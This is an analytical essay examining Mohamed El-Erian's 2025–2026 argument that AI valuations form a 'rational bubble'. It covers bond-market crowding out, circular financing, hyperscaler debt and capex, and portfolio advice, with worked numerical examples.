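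Several other bubbles also had lasting payoffs. The British railway mania of the 1840s left railways, and Hirano and colleagues point out that even the bicycle mania of the 1890s followed the invention of the pneumatic tyre, which later mattered for cars and aircraft. El-Erian could accept this, since he claims only that "the majority" of big historical bubbles lacked such payoffs, but calling a bubble rational would then give investors very little comfort.

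Even large businesses that sold the equipment and software of the internet boom were poor investments. Seven of the boom's most valuable companies, including Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and Nokia, together lost 60% over the following ten years, according to The Globe and Mail.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks it is premature to call AI valuations a bubble, because many so-called bubbles pay off in the long run. He gives the example of Amazon, whose shares eventually rose far above their dot-com peak. But investors in 1999 didn't know which company would succeed as Amazon did. El-Erian deals with that problem better than Cowen, because he assumes that most of the choices will be wrong.

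### Objections

Thousandfold returns go to people who invest early in tiny companies, but most of the money in the AI rally is in enormous ones. Sarkar and Wells put Nvidia's market value at $4.49 trillion in March 2026, Alphabet's at $3.71 trillion and Microsoft's at $3.02 trillion. A thousandfold gain would make Nvidia worth about $4,500 trillion, more than thirty times the world's annual output. Even OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when El-Erian wrote his essay.

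The best reply is that he never applied these odds to the giants. On CNBC he was talking about money going to different AI companies "at the micro level", and he told Yahoo Finance that investors were taking a venture capital approach. A large company can have good reasons to invest heavily for far lower returns, since it has existing customers to serve and a business to defend. I think that reply works for start-ups, but the essay opens with readers' worries about their retirement accounts, which mostly hold the giants. El-Erian would need a separate argument that the giants' shares are worth their price, and he doesn't make one.

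Spending that is rational for each company can be wasteful for all of them together. For example, two companies might compete for a market worth $100 billion, which they split in proportion to what they spend. If each spends $10 billion, each gets $50 billion and is left with $40 billion. If one raises its spending to $30 billion, it gets three quarters of the market and is left with $45 billion, while its rival is left with $15 billion. The rival then does better by matching the increase, which leaves each company with $20 billion, half of what it would have had if neither had raised its spending. El-Erian's "arms race between giants" looks a lot like this, driven by the belief that falling behind is worse than overspending.

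He would reply that the extra $40 billion pays for research and data centres that may benefit everyone, as the dot-com investment did. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2026), server capacity that seemed excessive in 2001 had become essential by 2005, and productivity growth stayed surprisingly strong as the bubble burst. This is a good reply for research, which rivals can learn from, and for power supply and buildings. It is weaker for chips, which may be obsolete within a few years, whereas fibre-optic cable can sit in the ground for decades until someone needs it.

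The hardest problem to answer is that almost any outcome would seem to prove El-Erian right. He called the excitement rational, which would fit AI shares soaring, but he also said there would be tears, which would fit many of them crashing. In the worked example, if the start-ups' real chance of success were 1 in 2,000, the portfolio would pay back only half the money on average, and all 100 would fail 95% of the time instead of 82%. An investor who saw them all fail would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the bet had been wise.

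During a sell-off in technology shares in June 2026, El-Erian again spoke of a rational bubble and argued that overinvesting in a transformative innovation is better than underinvesting, according to the interview summary *Mohamed El-Erian's Fed warning* (2026).

Still, parts of the argument are testable. It would be wrong if AI became widespread without raising productivity, or if the winners' profits did not cover the losers' losses. Those tests will take years, and El-Erian has set no date or figure for either, so for now the argument is less useful as a forecast than as an explanation of why sensible people invest in companies that will probably fail.

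### Subran, Dalio, and Johnson and Novelli

Ludovic Subran, the chief investment officer of Allianz, where El-Erian is an adviser, rejected the word "bubble" in September 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the American market a boom "underpinned by fundamentals", though a fragile one. The S&P 500 traded at about 23 times expected earnings, compared with a 20-year average of 16 and 14 for European shares. But analysts expected earnings to grow by 15% a year for five years in America and by 10% in Europe. Dividing each ratio by the expected growth rate gives 1.5 for America and 1.4 for Europe, so American shares look only slightly more expensive.

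Unlike El-Erian, Subran offers a test of price, but it depends heavily on the earnings forecasts. Earnings that grow 15% a year double in five years, while at 10% they rise by only 61%. Subran himself warned that a sharp slowdown in the largest companies' spending would lower profit forecasts across technology and related industries.

Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, was gloomier about returns. In November 2025 he put the AI bubble at "about 80%" of the euphoria before the crashes of 1929 and 2000, and in January he said it was in its early stages (Bove, 2026). He expected easy monetary policy to inflate it further. He advised against selling merely because there is a bubble, but warned that returns over the ten years after such levels are usually very low (Fortune, 2025). Dalio and El-Erian agree that AI could transform the economy. Dalio's warning is more useful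 to someone saving for retirement, because it concerns returns on shares bought at today's prices.

In *Manias, panics and artificial intelligence*, the economists Johnson and Novelli (2025) drew on Charles Kindleberger's history of financial manias to ask whether the boom was building anything real, how much of it relied on debt and how people would use the result. These questions interested them more than whether to call it a bubble. They had no doubt that the boom was building something, since companies were putting up data centres as well as bidding up shares. The financing was mixed. Senior executives at large companies in traditional industries told them they expected AI to save money, but almost none could confidently name a new source of revenue. This matches El-Erian's complaint that companies treat AI as a way to cut costs.

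Johnson and Novelli also asked who would benefit. Most of the gains on shares will go to people who are already wealthy, because they own most of the shares. Workers who lose their jobs to AI will benefit only if they can quickly find new, productive jobs. Many people did so during the railway boom in countries whose institutions let them start companies, learn skills and join unions. Elsewhere, large waves of automation caused serious trouble in the labour market, and sometimes productivity gains were disappointing too. El-Erian's essay mentions inequality only as one of the problems that faster growth would make easier to solve.

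## Debt, circular financing and the risk of contagion

### Cockroaches and termites

In the autumn of 2025, El-Erian was calling AI a rational bubble and also answering questions about bad loans. A car lender and a car parts supplier had gone bankrupt in the United States, and several banks had disclosed trouble with large commercial loans. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, warned that anyone who sees one cockroach will probably see more. On CNBC on 20 October, El-Erian agreed that more cases would follow, but he thought they were isolated. "They're not termites," he said, meaning that they weren't weakening the financial system itself (ThinkAdvisor, 2025).

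He told Yahoo Finance in November that cockroaches are credit accidents, which are unpleasant and come in groups, whereas termites eat away at the foundations. He expected more cockroaches because investors had "stretched really far for additional returns", sometimes by investing in assets they couldn't check properly. But he thought a shock to the whole system was unlikely, according to Lichtenberg.

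The companies that had failed had nothing to do with AI. Mishra's February 2026 article put El-Erian's remarks about cockroaches next to the bond sales of large technology companies, which makes the remarks look like a new warning about AI debt. The article almost certainly repeats the November interview, because it names the same Yahoo programme and has the same phrases, including "there will be tears" and a worry that poorer households' troubles would "contaminate upwards". So it is poor evidence of what El-Erian thought in February.

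It is hard to tell cockroaches from termites when loans first go bad. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, said that the trouble in subprime mortgages was likely to be contained, and the financial crisis followed. A failed loan threatens the system only if the loss makes the lender fail, cut off other borrowers or sell assets in a hurry. El-Erian said little in 2025 about how AI losses might spread in this way, but much more in 2026.

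### January to June 2026

In his first column of the year, *The 2026 Outlook Calls for Recalibration*, published on 13 January, El-Erian (2026) argued that during 2025, huge bets on AI had been "masking various other unanswered questions", including weak job creation, the gap between rich and poor consumers, and public debt. He expected fears of a bubble to make investors choosier, so that governments could no longer count on AI to make up for bad policy.

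Ten days later, El-Erian (2026) turned to the debt behind the boom in the Financial Times column *The twin 'factories' spurring global growth are both at risk*. He praised American capital markets for funding AI so cheaply, but worried about a "painful deleveraging process" if AI failed to make enough money. In a deleveraging, many borrowers cut their debts at once by selling assets and spending less, which pushes down prices and incomes for everyone else. He put the probability of continued steady growth at no more than 50% and considered a boom as likely as 1970s-style stagflation. If steady growth has the full 50%, stagflation has 25%.

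By February, investors were moving out of technology and into older industries and emerging markets. El-Erian thought they were just swapping one broad bet for another. In *Rotation isn't the answer to the tech uncertainty*, a Yahoo Finance column that Gramercy dated 7 February, he advised picking individual investments instead. He wrote that when prices fall fast, investors sell good assets to raise cash, so a patient buyer can get even the best AI companies at a discount.

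That advice works only if the fall ends before the buyer runs out of money. In a May column, El-Erian argued that falls might last longer. Investors had come to expect help from government spending as well as the Fed, a belief he called the "policy put", so they treated every drop as a "virtually automatic buying opportunity". He thought policymakers still wanted to help but had less room to do it, because inflation had been above the Fed's target for five years and governments that borrow more to support the economy now pay much higher interest. Ma (2026) reported on the column in *Financial markets are losing the security blanket*.

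El-Erian is right that the Fed would find it harder to cut interest rates while inflation is high, but it has other tools for stopping contagion. In March 2023, with inflation at about 5%, the Fed raised rates and also set up emergency lending for banks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Even if the Fed kept banks from failing, shareholders in AI companies could still lose a lot of money and not be rescued.

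In June, El-Erian distinguished the willingness to spend from the ability to spend. He wrote in *Mohamed El-Erian warns that the willingness to keep spending will eventually outpace…* that companies were borrowing to invest while still buying back their own shares, and that a Bank of America survey showed fund managers holding extraordinarily little cash. Investors with little cash can't buy much in a sell-off unless they sell something else. Later that month, he told Yahoo Finance that he worried about an "air pocket" between building AI infrastructure and earning money from it, according to *Mohamed El-Erian's Fed warning*. Such a gap is dangerous for companies that have borrowed, because they owe interest whether or not the revenue has arrived.

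### Crowding out

On CNBC on 13 July, El-Erian compared how much technology companies, governments and other borrowers wanted to raise with how much investors had to lend. Without higher yields, he said, "it just doesn't add up" (*There's no way this bond market can fund the markets' needs without higher yields*, 2026). He also said that the stock market was fairly priced on average, though he couldn't tell which companies would win. A week later, he predicted on CNBC that companies would build too much AI infrastructure, and that this would probably become clear in three to four years.

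Economists call his argument about bonds "crowding out". Suppose savers will lend $1,000 billion a year at an interest rate of 4%, and $100 billion more for each half-point rise. The government borrows $600 billion whatever the rate. Ordinary companies borrow $400 billion at 4%, and $100 billion less for each half-point rise, so lending equals borrowing at 4%.

Suppose AI companies now want to borrow $200 billion whatever the interest rate. The rate rises to 4.5%, at which savers lend $1,100 billion and ordinary companies borrow only $300 billion. Half of the AI companies' money comes from extra saving and half from companies that gave up their own projects. The government borrows as much as before but pays an extra $3 billion a year in interest.

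El-Erian saw the same thing happen when Amazon sold bonds in July. Investors had to sell other assets to buy them, he said, and the bond sale still went poorly. The assumption that AI companies hardly care about the interest rate is also realistic. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described much of the corporate borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expected high returns from AI.

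El-Erian made his strongest claim in a New York Times essay on 20 August, in which he blamed four new forces for raising the rate on new 30-year American government bonds to 5.3%, the highest since 2007. Technology companies' borrowing was the "most notable", according to passages quoted in *El-Erian looks at the bond market*. Gramercy listed the others as the retreat of foreign buyers, a surge in real yields and spillovers into allied countries' debt. The surge in real yields, which are what bonds pay after inflation, doesn't really belong on the list because it is part of what he was trying to explain.

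Ma (2026) reported in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt…* that American companies with good credit ratings sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds from January to July 2026, 27% more than a year earlier. The investment strategist Ed Yardeni noted that investors had accepted AI companies' bonds for barely any extra yield over government debt. He concluded that government yields had risen instead, because money going into corporate bonds wasn't going into Treasuries. By July the corporate market also showed signs of strain. Investors ordered nearly $5 of bonds for every dollar the largest cloud companies sold in February, but less than $2 in July, according to Fortune (2026).

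In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, Karoui, a strategist at El-Erian's old firm, PIMCO, disagreed about the cause. Ten-year government yields rose 0.51 percentage points between late February and late May. Karoui attributed 0.38 points of that to investors expecting higher rates from the Fed, and only 0.13 to the term premium, the extra yield investors want for lending for a long time, which a glut of bonds should raise.

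This is good evidence about the spring, but the split relies on a statistical model and doesn't cover the summer's bond sales. AI spending may also push up the expected Fed rate by boosting demand, which would raise everyone's borrowing costs even if investors readily bought the bonds.

A rough calculation also suggests that El-Erian overstated the effect in August. A 27% increase to $1.7 trillion is about $360 billion of extra bonds, or a little over 1% of American GDP. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that extra federal debt worth 1% of GDP raises interest rates by about 0.02 percentage points. If corporate debt has a similar effect, even ten times as much extra borrowing would add only about 0.2 points. Markets may react more sharply when many very long bonds are issued at once, and El-Erian was also counting future borrowing. Still, his September article in Project Syndicate, *AI's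 Market Path Will Get Bumpier*, seems more accurate in calling AI borrowing only "a factor" in higher rates, including mortgage rates.

He wrote in that essay that AI might eventually ease problems such as high debt and inequality, but for now the cost of building it could make them worse, and the political reaction could slow its adoption. Home buyers already pay more for their mortgages, while the productivity gains may be years away.

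In October he told CNBC that tighter money would hurt housing and consumer credit more than large technology companies, according to EconoTimes. He also welcomed the growing differences between AI companies' shares, because investors were starting to look at earnings and balance sheets. That is reassuring about the strongest companies, but weaker ones may find it harder to borrow just when they need to.

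### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier lends to a customer or buys a stake in it, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. El-Erian warned in his November essay, *Portfolio Regime Change?*, that such deals had made AI companies so dependent on one another that trouble at one could suddenly spread to all of them.

Suppose a chipmaker lends $10 billion to an AI lab. The lab pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for a year of computing. The cloud company borrows another $20 billion from banks and buys $30 billion of chips from the chipmaker. All three companies look healthy, even though a third of the chipmaker's $30 billion in reported sales came from its own loan.

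The next year, the lab is supposed to pay the cloud company $10 billion out of its own revenue, but it earns only $2 billion and goes bankrupt. The chipmaker loses the $10 billion it lent. The cloud company has lost its only tenant, so it sells its chips second-hand for $12 billion, gives the proceeds to the banks and fails as well. The banks lose $8 billion. The chipmaker also loses the cloud company's planned order for another $30 billion of chips.

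The lab fell $8 billion short, and its lenders and the cloud company's lenders together lost $18 billion. If the lab had raised its first $10 billion from outside shareholders, they would have taken that loss, and the chipmaker would have lost only the sales. Because the chipmaker financed its customer, it lost money on the loan and lost sales at the same time. During the boom, the loan also made demand look stronger than it was, which may have persuaded the banks to lend.

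Carmakers and suppliers in many other industries lend to their customers. This is much safer with millions of unrelated customers than with a few AI labs that all depend on the same technology. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, sums up the danger as "Different deals, same customer." A lender may own a dozen AI loans and think it has spread its risk, even though one company's revenue supports most of them.

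The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that 14 deals had produced $1.4 trillion of circular orders on $650 billion of loans, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. In October the IMF warned that the deals could deepen a fall in the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

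A month later, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). The two totals probably measure different things, one the orders and the other the money behind them, since two thirds of just over $1 trillion is close to $650 billion. Either way, debt makes up most of the funding, so lenders would share the losses with shareholders.

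### Spending by companies and households

El-Erian's November essay also describes how a fall in AI shares could weaken the economy even if no company defaults. AI has supported growth through capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. It has also made shareholders feel richer and spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. If AI shares fell, both kinds of spending could fall too.

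A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, so a rich company can keep building. But a start-up that pays its bills by selling shares has to sell more of them to raise the same amount, or cut back. Executives at the larger companies may also read the fall as a demand from shareholders to spend less. Their suppliers would then lose orders and lay people off. Karoui doubts that AI bonds have pushed up government yields, but agrees with El-Erian about this danger and considers an unwinding of AI capex the top risk to markets and the economy, according to ION Analytics' *PIMCO multi-asset credit strategist on the AI infrastructure buildout versus adoption*.

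The wealth effect could be bigger. Mishra reported that Moody's Analytics, an economic research company, has a scenario in which AI disappoints and shareholders lose almost $20 trillion. Economists often estimate that people cut their annual spending by two to five cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At three cents, $20 trillion of losses would cut spending by $600 billion a year, about 2% of American GDP. That would be enough to cause a recession in a slow year. Some of the cut would fall on other countries, because foreigners own many American shares.

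The damage would start with richer households, who own most of the shares. The top fifth account for roughly 40% of American consumer spending, according to BlackRock. In 2025 El-Erian had worried that poorer households would run out of money and that this would hurt everyone else. By November 2026 he was counting on richer households to support the economy, and their spending depended partly on AI shares.

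The two effects can also reinforce each other. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and advertisers cut their budgets when consumers spend less. Alphabet and Meta would then have less cash for data centres, and the chipmakers' shares would fall again.

### Capex, debt and cash flow

Whether all this would amount to termites depends largely on how much the companies owe compared with what they earn. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2026, Alphabet announced capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, nearly double the 2025 figure, according to Runnymede Capital Management (2026). Amazon planned about $200 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The three together planned roughly $500 billion, compared with a little under $300 billion in 2025.

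The Corner's *Debt issuance linked to investment in AI could reach $200,000 M by 2026* reports a forecast by the Swiss bank Pictet that the hyperscalers' AI-related debt sales would grow from $98 billion in 2025 to about $200 billion in 2026. Even if Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sold all of that debt, it would pay for only about 40% of their planned capex. Most of the money still comes from their own businesses, which is the best reason to doubt that an AI bust would look like 2008.

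Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, was more worried about the trend. In December 2025 he pointed out that technology companies were selling more bonds than in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation. He contrasted them with the internet companies of that time, which had little debt, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat to the financial system'*.

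Zandi is right about Pets.com, but the heavily indebted telecommunications companies are the better comparison for companies building data centres. Debt also has to be judged against the income available to repay it. A company with $100 billion of annual profit can carry several times the debt that bankrupted Global Crossing.

That cushion is shrinking, though. In 2025 Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion of cash, and it had $73 billion left after capex of about $91 billion. If its operations brought in the same amount in 2026, capex of $180 billion would leave it $15 billion short. It could cover the gap by cutting share buybacks instead of borrowing. Continuum Economics' *AI Optimism and Credit Markets?* warns that capex is quickly using up the hyperscalers' spare cash, and that credit markets could become more sensitive if the AI labs' revenue growth slows.

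Official bond figures also leave out some obligations. Ma mentions one estimate that puts the industry's "hidden borrowing" at $1.65 trillion. *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has criticised poor disclosure of the assets that borrowers pledge to lenders. If lenders don't know who has a claim on which chips, they may stop lending to everyone as soon as one borrower fails.

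The weak points are probably outside the richest companies. OpenAI doesn't have the profits to cover its commitments. Shay Boloor, a market strategist interviewed by Paoli, thought its failure would do little harm to the larger technology companies but could hurt Oracle, which relies on its business. PIMCO found that signs of broad disruption in credit markets "remain limited" despite the surge in AI borrowing. That fits El-Erian's cockroaches better than his termites, but credit markets were also calm in early 2007, shortly before the financial crisis.

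### The portfolio advice of November 2026

El-Erian thought it was too early to move into other shares and trust government bonds to cushion losses again, as many analysts recommended when technology shares fell after the midterm elections. In his November essay, he recommended companies with strong balance sheets and pricing power, and "more cash (and fewer bonds)" as protection.

A strong balance sheet matters more after interest rates rise. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year before interest. One owes $20 billion and the other $100 billion, and both have to replace all their 3% loans with 6% loans. The first company's profit falls from $9.4 billion to $8.8 billion, while the second's falls from $7 billion to $4 billion. Pricing power, the ability to raise prices without losing many customers, helps when inflation raises costs.

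The advice on bonds is more debatable. If yields rise by one percentage point, a new 30-year bond paying 5.3% loses about 13% of its value. If they fall by one point, it gains about 17%. Cash barely changes in value either way. Bonds therefore protect a portfolio well when shares fall because the economy is weakening, and badly when shares fall because yields are rising.

El-Erian fears the second case. Inflation has stayed high, and he expected the Fed to "show no patience" before raising rates again, although in July he had predicted no increases. Foreign governments also seem less keen to hold American debt. But if confidence in AI collapsed, technology companies would probably borrow much less, which would remove one of his reasons for distrusting bonds. He concedes that in November the worries that hurt technology shares also lowered borrowing costs and let government bonds act as a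 temporary buffer. Karoui argues that bonds cushion losses better now that they start from higher yields, though PIMCO makes its money by managing bonds. For someone mainly afraid of an AI bust, holding both bonds and cash seems safer than replacing the bonds with cash.

El-Erian also recommended private capital in emerging markets, as he had in February, when he compared private credit there to the American market 15 years earlier. He may be right that good borrowers in those countries struggle to get loans from local banks, but Gramercy, the firm he chairs, specialises in emerging markets and sells investments of this kind.
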